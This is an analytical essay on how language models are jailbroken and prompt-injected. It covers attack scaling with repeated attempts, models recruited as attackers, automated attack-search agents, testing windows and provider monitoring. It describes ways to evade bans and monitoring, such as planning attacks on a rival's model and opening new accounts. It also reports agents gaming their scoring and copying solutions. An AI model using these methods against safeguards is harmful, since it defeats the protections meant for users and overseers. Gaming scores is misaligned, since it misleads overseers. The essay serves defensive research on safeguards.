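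An attacker also does better when it can see the target's reasoning. 3.8 Flash never broke Argon within 150 attempts when the reasoning was hidden, but it succeeded in 8 per cent of scenarios when the reasoning was visible. Argon attacking itself without seeing the reasoning succeeded in 13 per cent. This is direct evidence for one of the advantages OpenAI counts on besides a newer model. The advantage seems large enough to replace a good part of a capability lead, and developers can have both.

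### Many attempts in place of skill

Panfilov's attackers had to stop after 25 attempts, but a real attacker might make thousands. Small chances of success add up over that many attempts, as they did in the GPT-5.6 figures, but progress slows once only the hard requests are left.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses this mixture of easy and hard cases to explain a regularity in earlier jailbreak experiments, where the negative logarithm of the average success rate fell as a power of the number of attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) derives a related formula. It gives each request its own chance of success per attempt, and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β. After a large number of attempts N,

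share of requests still unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α), where C = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

and Γ is the gamma function. A small α means that many requests are very hard to break. If α is 0.5, for example, the attacker must make four times as many attempts to halve the number of unbroken requests. If α is 0.25, it needs 16 times as many.

This gives a rough estimate of how many extra attempts make up for a less capable model. In the version of the earlier example with b = +0.79, the open-weight attacker still fails on 45 per cent of requests after 25 attempts, and the internal attacker fails on 23 per cent. The open-weight attacker would match that with about 100 attempts if α is 0.5, or about 400 if α is 0.25. Even 400 attempts is not many for a program. These numbers are only illustrative, because α varies between targets and real attackers often revise their wording between attempts.

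Even unskilled repetition can work on weakly protected models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent each harmful request to open-weight models 100 times without changing the wording. At least one attempt succeeded for half of the requests when a language model graded the responses, and for all of them under a cruder grader that looks for keywords. The gap between graders was even larger for attacks in less common languages, which had a success rate of 96 per cent with the keyword grader and 2.7 per cent with the language-model grader. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed which of two attacks ranked higher. Attackers can therefore only be compared safely within a single study that holds these choices fixed.

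Researchers disagree about how far the curves can be extrapolated. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) found that attack success doesn't follow a fixed power law. About 10,000 attempts were enough to jailbreak mid-sized open-weight models on most of its prompts, but not all. A theoretical paper, *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), proposes that growth in attack success can switch from polynomial to exponential. Neither paper supports extrapolating from the first 25 attempts to 10,000.

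The DeepMind results show that extra attempts can help an attacker considerably, but only if it has some realistic chance on each one. When Argon attacked itself, increasing the budget from 150 attempts to 320 raised its success rate from 13 to 34 per cent. If its attempts had been independent, the rate could have reached at most about 26 per cent (1 − 0.87^(320/150)). The agents were probably learning from their failures, although with 100 scenarios some of the difference could be luck. The Flash attackers made 150 attempts at each scenario against Argon without success.

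The attacker's goal also matters. Someone who wants a single forbidden answer needs a jailbreak to work only once, while someone building a service on it needs it to work nearly every time. *The Great Pretender* (2026) models this stricter standard, under which the measured success rate falls as the number of attempts grows. Persistence therefore helps the first attacker much more than the second.

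### Computing power on both sides

Developers can also spend more, and several experiments have compared how much each side gains from doing so. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) attacked three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen 2.5. Breaking the larger models took 20 times as much computing power with one attack and 2.8 times as much with another, but the final success rates were similar. The added expense would deter an amateur but would do little to deter a well-funded group.

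Adversarial training gives defenders better prospects. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) found that doubling the computing power a developer uses for adversarial training less than doubles the computing power an attacker needs to succeed as often as before. The attacker therefore has the advantage at any given model size, but the trend as models grow may favour the defender.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) later found something similar. It measured how much computing power a defender needs to bring a fixed attack's success rate down to 10 per cent and keep it there without damaging the model's ordinary performance. The amount grew as model size to the power of 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. But it fell as a share of the computing power used for the original training, from about 0.3 per cent for the smallest model to 0.03 per cent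 for the largest.

This is encouraging, but the main task was recognising spam, which is very different from protecting an agent that reads its user's email. The attacker's budget was also fixed, whereas real attackers will gain computing power and better models over time. A cautious conclusion is that a developer can keep pace with a given attack as its own models grow, but not necessarily with attacks it hasn't thought of.

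### Whether a strong tester finds what weak attackers find

All the success rates so far measure how many attacks work. The defenders' argument also requires the strong tester to find every attack that the weak attacker finds. Argon broke itself in 13 of DeepMind's scenarios and Kimi K3 broke Argon in about three, but we can't tell from these numbers whether the 13 include the three.

The most favourable evidence comes from the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which compared jailbreaks assembled by experts with ones assembled by an undirected random search from the same components. The experts succeeded more often against every model. On the two most vulnerable models, Grok and Gemini, experts and random search did best in nearly the same subject areas (a rank correlation of 0.93 across ten combinations of model and area). The *AI Security Leaderboard* interprets this to mean that experts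 exploit the same weak points more effectively rather than finding different kinds. If so, a strong tester would cover most of what a weak attacker finds. However, some of this agreement arose because both sides used the same components. Two attackers can also do well in the same subject area with entirely different attacks.

Research on software flaws is less reassuring. These flaws are only an analogy for jailbreaks, but they are easier to count and match. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran 24 configurations of AI models twice each, and together they found 265 distinct security flaws. The best configuration found 160 (60 per cent), and 38 were each found by only one model. A developer who repaired everything the best configuration found would still leave 105 flaws for the others to find. Any single weak attacker would find only some of those, but a developer faces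 many attackers at once.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested models on 95 known flaws that AI systems had originally discovered. Four passes with the strongest model found 65 of them. One pass with each of the four leading models would be expected to find 68, and the pooled results of 40 runs reached 84. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), which compared simulated break-ins, helps explain why weaker models can add to what stronger ones find. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in only 56 per cent of its runs, compared with 85 per cent for Gemini Flash-Lite, but it took 98 different routes in 100 runs. Flash-Lite was more reliable partly because it kept to a familiar approach, so it could miss other ways in.

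Jailbreaks could turn out to be a smaller or larger problem than these figures suggest. Training a model against one attack can also protect it from similar attacks that nobody tried, whereas fixing one software flaw usually leaves unrelated flaws in place. But *AutoPI* (2026), which reviews experiments on jailbreaks and prompt injections, reports that adversarial training helps least against attacks unlike those in the training data. Training on attacks that use a wider range of skills improves resistance to unfamiliar jailbreaks even when the amount of training data stays the same.

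*AutoPI* also shows that a defence can lower the success rate of attacks while leaving most of the vulnerabilities in place. It tested three defences against prompt injection, which removed 18.8, 12.5 and 7.3 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities it had found. The defence that lowered the success rate most did not remove the most vulnerabilities, and none of the three reduced the number of injection methods that worked at least once. An attacker with a less common method would have had much the same prospects as before.

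So a stronger tester probably doesn't cover every weaker attacker, though it may well cover most of them. Developers can improve coverage by rewarding their test attackers for variety, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind both do, and by measuring how varied the attacks are as well as how often they succeed, as *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) recommends. They can also test with weaker models as well as their best one. In *HoF-Bench*, twelve passes split between three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while four passes with the strongest model found 65 for $128. If jailbreaks behave similarly, testing only with the newest model would find fewer of them for more money.

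## How long models stay inside the developer

Developers announce when they release a model but seldom say when their staff started using it, so outsiders have to estimate the holding time from other events. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The holding time starts when staff can use the model for their work. Most available dates mark earlier or later events, and the choice of date can change the estimate by months.

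### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

The two longest cases come from *How useful is the information you get*, Buck and Anders's Redwood Research essay on inside knowledge. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after finishing its pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text). It later kept o1, its first reasoning model, secret for about ten months.

Both figures probably overstate the holding time. A model fresh from pretraining can continue a text but hasn't learned to follow instructions, so GPT-4 would have needed more training before it was much use for attacks. The ten months for o1 run from November 2023, when a project called Q* already existed, to the release in September 2024. The early prototype may have been much weaker than the model OpenAI released.

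In summer 2025, an OpenAI model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers wrote in late August that the public would not get the model for months. OpenAI had released GPT-5 earlier that month, so it was selling one new model while holding back another that was better at mathematics.

Of these cases, only Claude Mythos Preview has a known start of internal use. According to Buck and Anders, Anthropic published evaluation results one month after deploying the model internally. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version in March 2026. In April Anthropic gave a restricted group of organisations access, and in June it released a model of the same class to everyone. Access therefore came about one month after internal deployment for the restricted group and about three months after for the general public.

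OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra internally for at least 27 days before releasing it. On 7 August 2026, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached its "critical" level of capability. It released Astra on 3 September. The full holding time must have been longer than 27 days, because OpenAI would have needed to use the model for some time before the announcement to judge how well it could hack.

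OpenAI never released the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. It held the model back in late September because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November.

Staff may have been using GPT-6.2 well before then. In September, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had solved a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In the forum post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) guesses from the labels on an OpenAI chart that this model was either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model that shared its pretraining. If it was GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI kept it internal for at least seven weeks.

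In a similar case at Anthropic, one of the company's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture more than 150 years old, with the help of an internal research version of Claude, as Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) adds that the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, tools for checking proofs by computer, say they have verified the proof. The model was still internal on 24 November.

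The table includes three more releases for which outside testers' dates are available.

| Model | What the start date marks | Start | Release | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project known to exist | November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Competition result | July 2025 | Unreleased in late August 2025 | More than 1 month |
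| GPT-5 | First outside test | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 4 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | First outside test | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | First outside test | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use | About March 2026 | April 2026, restricted | About 1 month |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's public warning | 7 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | At least 4 weeks |
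| GPT-6.1 Astra | Known to be in internal tests | September 2026 | None | No end date |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Possible use in mathematics | September 2026 | 17 November 2026 | At least 7 weeks, if gw is right |

The last column is not reliable enough to support an average or a conclusion that holding times steadily declined. The measured period starts too early in the early cases and too late in most of the later ones, so the holding time would appear to shrink even if it had stayed the same. The sample is also biased in both directions. People remember GPT-4 and o1 because OpenAI held them for so long, while models that a developer never releases usually leave no dates.

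### Whether the wait is getting longer

The gap between internal and public models will probably widen, according to an AI Frontiers commentary with a co-author at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A company whose model speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to competitors. In 2025 Google was already encouraging its engineers to use an internal coding assistant trained on proprietary data. Buck and Anders think competition now leads developers to release models soon after evaluating them, so they doubt that OpenAI could still hold back a leading model for seven months.

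The two sources disagree less than they appear to. "Soon after evaluation" excludes the evaluation period, when the developer has the model and the public doesn't. If staff spend two months testing a model and the company releases it a week later, both descriptions are accurate. Both sources also predict longer delays if AI starts to speed up AI research. Buck and Anders say that a company confident of being well ahead would feel less pressure to release its best model.

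For ordinary upgrades, the cases from 2025 and 2026 are compatible with Buck and Anders's view. The strongest models may be an exception. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their products. Staff are discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no measurements, but the mathematical results make the claim fairly credible. The employees' motive is safety, not the commercial advantage AI Frontiers had in mind.

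Neither company has announced a general halt to releases. Exame notes that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol are separate from the unreleased systems under debate. So developers may be releasing regular upgrades within weeks or a few months while keeping their most capable models internal for much longer. The lead could then be large even while new products keep appearing, if developers use those internal models to test safeguards.

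### What the same weeks are worth

A developer that always keeps its models internal for two months will have a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. OpenAI has published figures that suggest how much this could matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers track their models' log-perplexity, a measure of how well the models predict text they haven't seen. Lower values mean better predictions.

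Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is seven times as fast. At the earlier rate, the seven months between GPT-4's pretraining and its release would have been worth

0.022 × 7/12 ≈ 0.013.

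At the later rate, OpenAI makes the same improvement in about a month. By this measure, a model that a developer holds for one month in late 2026 is as far ahead of its previous release as a model held for seven months would once have been.

That is probably too generous, because log-perplexity measures only pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from training models further after pretraining and teaching them to reason. The earlier rate therefore understates how fast its models were improving, which makes the sevenfold acceleration an overestimate. Mowshowitz also warns that changes in how models split text can affect the scores.

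The faster pace may not last. gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research all at once and used spare computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing, and only partly to automation, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. But Pachocki thinks AI-driven research could bring a surge of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, which would keep the pace high.

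A different measure suggests a much smaller gap, at least between versions of the same model. METR published a graph of the capabilities of Anthropic's models that included some unreleased ones. In another forum post, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) notes that two of the unreleased models have the same dates as public models and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. That is about three weeks of progress at 29 points a year. dprkay assumes that each pair comes from the same pretrained model, which METR has not confirmed. If this is right, an unreleased version of a model gives its developer little advantage over users of the public version, and a substantial lead requires a new generation of model.

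New generations can also bring sudden jumps. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for over a year when it upgraded to one with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Free Press Journal reports that groundbreaking results then came one after another. Pachocki stresses that it would have been hard to predict which abilities would appear at which score. Skill at attacking safeguards might improve just as unevenly. Google DeepMind, for example, found Gemini 4 Argon far better at prompt injection than the three Flash models. A month with the right model could therefore be more useful than six months with its predecessor.

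### Time for testing

Much of the time a model spends inside the developer is unsuitable for testing the safeguards it will ship with, because the developer is still training the model and adjusting its refusals and filters. A tester who starts early attacks a version that customers will never use, and one who waits for the final version may have only days to test it.

This problem is most severe for outside testers. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists the periods of access that developers and testers have disclosed. miclchen compiled the list with an AI model and spot-checked it. Many releases are missing because nobody disclosed how long testers had.

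| Model | Outside tester | Disclosed time |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (2024) | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (2025) | METR | 7 days, on an earlier version |
| GPT-5 (2025) | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | SecureBio | 8 days, on two pre-release versions |

How long a developer holds a model can be a poor guide to how long outside testers have with it. OpenAI had the o1 project for at least ten months, but METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024 and finished its evaluation on 9 September, three days before the release. For GPT-4, by contrast, OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, although it didn't say how long each of them had access.

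Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. METR had nearly that long with GPT-5, which it first received four weeks before release. Apollo Research, another testing organisation, received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment because the experiments it needed to develop would have taken too long.

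In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers were getting days to test models, when they used to get weeks. miclchen's list only partly supports this. AISI had less time with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but METR had more time with GPT-5 than with o1-preview.

Testers can also do less than the number of days suggests, because they often share a single connection to the model with capped usage. This makes rare failures easier to miss. If an attack works once in a thousand attempts, a tester who can make 500 attempts has a 39 per cent chance of seeing it succeed (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰), while one who can make 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. After release, attackers as a group can make far more attempts than either.

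Developers can test for longer and without caps, so they may have attacked a model thoroughly even when outsiders had only short access, but outsiders can rarely confirm how well the developer did. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them, which makes it hard to demand more time. Some testers want access during training instead, mainly because they worry about what a model might do inside the company. Earlier access would also let them prepare their attacks before the final version arrives.

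Late changes can weaken safeguards too. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than earlier models, and it adjusted which high-risk requests the new models refuse, according to the system card Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz says this fixed only part of the problem. Testing an earlier model more thoroughly would not have revealed the weakness, because it first appeared in the new models.

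### Testing with the same model or a later one

Before releasing a model, a developer can test it by attacking it with the same model or with its successor, if the successor is ready. If the developer uses the same model, its capability lead over outsiders ends on release day, when they can run an equally capable attacker, though the developer keeps its other advantages.

In this case, the holding time still helps, but it protects the models already on the market rather than the new one. While the new model is internal, the developer can use it to attack those models, and it is stronger than anything their attackers have.

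Testing a new model with its successor requires the two to overlap inside the company. Write H for the holding time and G for the time between one model becoming usable internally and the next. The developer then has

H − G

months to attack the first model with the second before release. If it holds each model for three months and has a new one every two, it gets one month. If it holds each model for only one month, the successor arrives a month after the release, and the developer has to repair a product that attackers can already use. Releasing models quickly can therefore remove the capability lead over their users at launch, even if the developer's research is moving as fast as before.

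In DeepMind's experiments, Argon broke Gemini 3.8 Flash more than twice as often as 3.8 Flash broke a copy of itself. A developer that tested 3.8 Flash only with itself would therefore have missed most of what Argon could do.

OpenAI seems to have had a suitable successor in November 2026. Its perplexity chart, published five days after GPT-6.2's release, includes an internal model that Mowshowitz places a further step ahead. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used that model to attack GPT-6.2's safeguards. In the best-documented case, OpenAI built GPT-Red, the attacker that helped harden GPT-5.6, on a model older than GPT-5.6. An unreleased model can give its developer a lead, but turning that lead into better safeguards takes staff time and computing power.

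### Release to vetted users

Developers increasingly add a stage between internal use and public release when only organisations they have approved can use the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, letting Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, look for flaws in its own software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a much shorter stage, in which a limited set of organisations got the model on the first day and paying users got it over the following days.

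Under a restricted release, a developer gives a model to an approved group before releasing it to the general public. The developer keeps its capability lead over the public until the general release, but its lead over anyone who gets into the approved group ends when that group receives the model. Few such people should get in, and the developer can watch their accounts closely. The risk still grows with the number of approved organisations, since at each one an employee could misuse their access or someone could steal a password.

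A developer can release a model to the public while restricting access to a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra publicly but planned to offer a version that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a smaller group that it approves separately. Ordinary customers therefore get most of the model's capability. Attackers would much prefer the version with fewer refusals, so restricting it preserves some protection after the public release.

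Mills describes a more restrictive possibility, in which companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders benefit through products for fields such as business, science and mathematics. An attacker would then have to work through a product designed for another purpose. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal would not by itself make it safe, because developers also have to manage the risks of training models and using them internally.

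### When a rival releases first

Attackers can use any company's released models, so a developer's lead depends on the best model on the market, not just on its own last release. Suppose a company's newest product scores 160 on a capability index and its internal model scores 166, a lead of 6 points. If a competitor then releases a model that scores 165, the lead immediately falls to 1 point, even though the company keeps its models internal for as long as before.

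The leading companies are close in capability. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic on Epoch AI's index until recently, but Mowshowitz reports that Epoch's results for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are about equal. Anthropic had therefore caught up within three months of GPT-6 Astra's release, even though OpenAI released a stronger model in that time. The order also depends on the test. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI claims GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a benchmark of multistep professional work.

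Delaying a release for safety reasons doesn't guarantee a company a longer lead over attackers. While OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its competitors could still release models of similar strength, and attackers could have used those to attack OpenAI's existing products. The delay would have preserved the lead only if the other companies had also waited or their models had refused to help attackers.

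## Released models used against safeguards

Before a model's release, outsiders who want to defeat its safeguards have to develop attacks with other models and can't test them on the target. After release, they can test attacks on the model directly and get help writing them from the model itself or from a rival company's equally capable model. The capability gap between attacker and target is then zero. At that gap, the formula in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* predicts a success rate of 31 or 69 per cent against the median target, depending on the sign of b.

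Practising on the target may matter as much as having a stronger attacking model. *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson et al., 2025) found that its attacking models couldn't produce useful attacks until they had interacted with the target.

### Models persuaded to attack

Kritz and colleagues at the AI company Scale AI tested whether someone with ordinary paid access could turn a commercial model into an attacker. Most capable models refuse when a user asks them to jailbreak another model. An experienced red-teamer wrote a conversation that got one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help. The team reused the conversation on 12 other models, and it worked on ten. The exceptions were an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which kept refusing, and DeepSeek-R1, which treated the harmful request as its own task.

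Each attacker planned an approach, held a conversation with the target and received a verdict from a separate grader. It then tried again with access to its earlier failed attempts, up to ten times per strategy. Each attacker first chose its own strategy and was then given eight written by human red-teamers. On 200 requests from HarmBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded against GPT-4o 97.5 per cent of the time, about as often as expert humans. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was a harder target: the best attacking model, OpenAI's o3, succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests, and some existing attack algorithms did better. The human strategies also helped more against this target, so part of the attackers' success came from people.

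The team also had models attack copies of themselves on 50 requests, without the human strategies. Over 12 months, the success rate rose by 28 per cent for Anthropic's models and by 66 per cent for both Google's and OpenAI's. Newer models are also better attackers, so the rise doesn't show that safeguards got weaker. Kritz and colleagues acknowledge that a low rate can mean either a strong safeguard or an incompetent attacker.

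### Reasoning models as attackers

*Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) used a simpler procedure, in which each attacker received one set of written instructions and then held a ten-turn conversation with the target on its own. The attackers were reasoning models, which work through a problem in a scratchpad, here hidden from the target, before they reply. Four attackers tried to get nine target models to fulfil 70 harmful requests.

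The headline success rate of 97.14 per cent means that 68 of the 70 requests got an answer with the highest harm grade from at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Even for cybercrime, the category where the attackers did best, only 7.89 per cent of the targets' individual replies received that grade. The headline figure is easy to misread, and *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey that has since added newer work, repeats it without explaining what it counts.

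Results varied widely between models. For 90 per cent of the requests, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-grade answer from at least one target. The figure was 87 per cent for Grok 3 Mini, 71 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 13 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, and sometimes mistakenly tried to prevent the jailbreak. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 gave top-grade answers to 90 per cent of the requests, GPT-4o to 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 to only two requests.

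Reasoning ability does not seem essential for an attacking model, although Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that it is. They base this on DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model and got only four top-grade answers from 900 messages when they used it as the attacker. But on a web page about the Kritz experiments, Scale AI reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, also not reasoning models, succeeded against GPT-4o 93 and 91 per cent of the time. Those experiments used a more elaborate procedure, which may have made up for the models' weaker planning.

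The attackers were also less autonomous than the title suggests. With only a brief order to jailbreak the target, they seemed unable to succeed, and they mostly used approaches suggested in their instructions. A simple defence worked well in a small test of ten requests. When the researchers attached a fixed safety reminder to every message the target received, only five of the 900 messages DeepSeek-R1 sent got a top-grade answer. The researchers did not check whether the reminder made the targets less useful for legitimate work.

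### Agents that search for attacks

In 2026 researchers used AI agents to develop new methods of attack as well as individual attacks. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents more than 30 published attack algorithms and a fixed computing budget, and told them to keep inventing and testing better algorithms. One target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that other developers can use as a filter. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 produced algorithms that got past it on 75 and 80 per cent of 40 new requests, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best existing algorithm.

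The agents also developed algorithms on three older models and then tested those algorithms on Meta-SecAlign-70B, an unrelated model specially trained to resist prompt injection. The best ones succeeded every time, compared with 82 per cent for the best existing algorithm after automatic tuning. But the agents mostly recombined known ideas, and did much worse without the library. They needed supervision, because Claude began to game the scoring in one run and an agent using GPT-5.5 tried to copy Claude's solutions in another.

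These algorithms need access to the target's weights, so attackers can't run them directly on a closed model. They are more of a threat to a company that builds its filter from a public model, because an attacker can practise on an identical copy in private.

*AutoRISE* (2026) ran an agent against two closed models, GPT-5.4 and the older o4-mini, with a filter in front of them. The filter blocked about 35 per cent of the prompts and the models refused others, so only about 40 per cent of attempts got a real response. The filter therefore slowed the search considerably, but the agent still found its first jailbreaks within nine of its 150 rounds. It needed different approaches for the two models, and adjusting known techniques was not enough.

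In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, automated attacks run without a human expert used a list of 7,826 harmful requests and obtained 1,315 confirmed harmful answers from Opus 4.8, 620 from Fable 5 and 1,282 from Fable 5.1. The higher count for Fable 5.1 than for Fable 5 may not mean that the newer model's safeguards are weaker, because the study used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1 and ran one of its attacks on Fable 5 only in part.

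| Study | Attacker | Target | Filters outside the target | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kritz and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | Any that OpenAI ran on its public service | 97.5% |
| Kritz and colleagues | o3 (April 2025) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | Any that Anthropic ran on its public service | 60.5% |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | Nine models from 2024 and 2025 | None added by the researchers | 90% of requests, on at least one target |
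| *Claudini* | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (October 2025) | None, but the target is itself a filter | 80% |
| *Claudini* | Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 (2026) | Meta-SecAlign-70B (2025) | None | 100% |

Most of these attackers were newer than their targets, so the table doesn't show what happens on release day, when the two are the same age. DeepSeek-R1 is a partial exception because it was about four months older than Claude Sonnet 4, the target that resisted best.

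### Refusal to help

Refusals to help with attacks cause problems even for researchers. Some models in the Kritz experiments agreed to help and then refused partway through, and DeepSeek-R1 often withdrew from a conversation after getting a harmful answer.

This restraint is weak because attack work looks like legitimate security testing. A company testing its own customer-service agent makes the same requests as an attacker. The model cannot reliably check who is asking, and if it refused all such requests, it would be useless to defenders. Kritz and colleagues also point out that if a model resists harmful requests more firmly than requests to attack other models, attackers can use the second kind of request to get around its refusal of the first.

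Attackers can also choose the most cooperative model. According to Scale AI, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly resisted attack work, but the October 2024 version was willing to do it. A developer whose model always refuses gains little protection if a competitor sells a similarly capable model that agrees. The refusals mainly protect competitors' products, so each developer has less reason to invest in them than would be best for the industry as a whole.

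### Monitoring and bans

The provider of a closed model can watch what its customers do. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop universal jailbreaks in its products. Anthropic monitored the filters on real traffic, and several outside groups, including AISI, attacked versions of them.

A simple model shows how much monitoring can add. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, the provider notices each failed attempt with probability d, and it bans the account at once. If attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of succeeding before the ban is

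s / (s + (1 − s) × d).

| Success per attempt (s) | Provider notices 2% of failures | Provider notices 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 68% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 9% | 1% |

Monitoring is most valuable when the model already resists most attacks, because the attacker then has to fail many times before succeeding. But a determined attacker can open new accounts. Ten accounts would raise the 17 per cent chance to about 85 per cent and the 1 per cent chance to about 9 per cent. How well bans work therefore depends on whether the provider recognises that the accounts belong to the same person.

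Real attackers may also leave less evidence than assumed in the model. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, most successful attacks needed only one or two revisions, so the provider would have had few failed attempts to notice. It could still detect the harmful answers afterwards and fix the weakness.

Attackers can hide their planning from the company under attack by using another company's model to do it. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet attacked GPT-4o, OpenAI received only the conversation with the target. Anthropic's service received both the planning and GPT-4o's replies, which Claude needed to revise its approach. Stopping such attacks early may require the two companies to share what they see, but they are competitors and owe their customers confidentiality.

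Prompt injection further weakens account bans, because someone who plants instructions on a web page doesn't need an account with the company whose agent reads it. They may want an account to practise with, but if they practise on their own agent and mailbox, they will look much like a developer testing a product.

### The cost of attempts

Attempts on a closed model cost money, but probably not enough to stop a serious attacker. In the Kritz experiments, an attacker could make ten tries with each of nine strategies, with six turns per try, for a maximum of 540 messages to the target per harmful request. If each message cost five cents to write and send, the total would be $27. The price matters more for an attack that needs many thousands of attempts, or for someone who wants to test every kind of harmful request.

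Users of closed models may also have to pay for more attempts because they can't retrain their attacking model. When Hu and colleagues updated their attacking model's weights during the attack, its average success rate within 120 attempts was 72.4 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent when the weights stayed fixed.

### Whether a model knows its own weaknesses

A model might be unusually good at attacking itself. The same training shaped both the attacker and the safeguards, so the model might produce wordings that work on it. If so, releasing the model would give attackers an advantage beyond its general capability, and a developer that tested only with other models could miss it.

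A high success rate against its own safeguards doesn't show that a model has a particular advantage in attacking itself, since the model may be a strong attacker and the safeguards weak. A fair test would compare the model with other attackers on the same target and adjust for how well each attacker does against other targets.

Google DeepMind's prompt-injection experiments come close to this design, because three Gemini Flash models each attacked themselves and one another. Against both Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the least successful attacker was the model itself. Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most successful attacker against itself, but also against the other two. Averaged on the logit scale, the odds of success were about 20 per cent lower for self-attacks than for attacks on the other two models. With only 100 scenarios, that difference could easily be due to chance, but there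 is no sign that the models have special insight into themselves. The comparison would miss any insight that all three share because Google trained them in similar ways.

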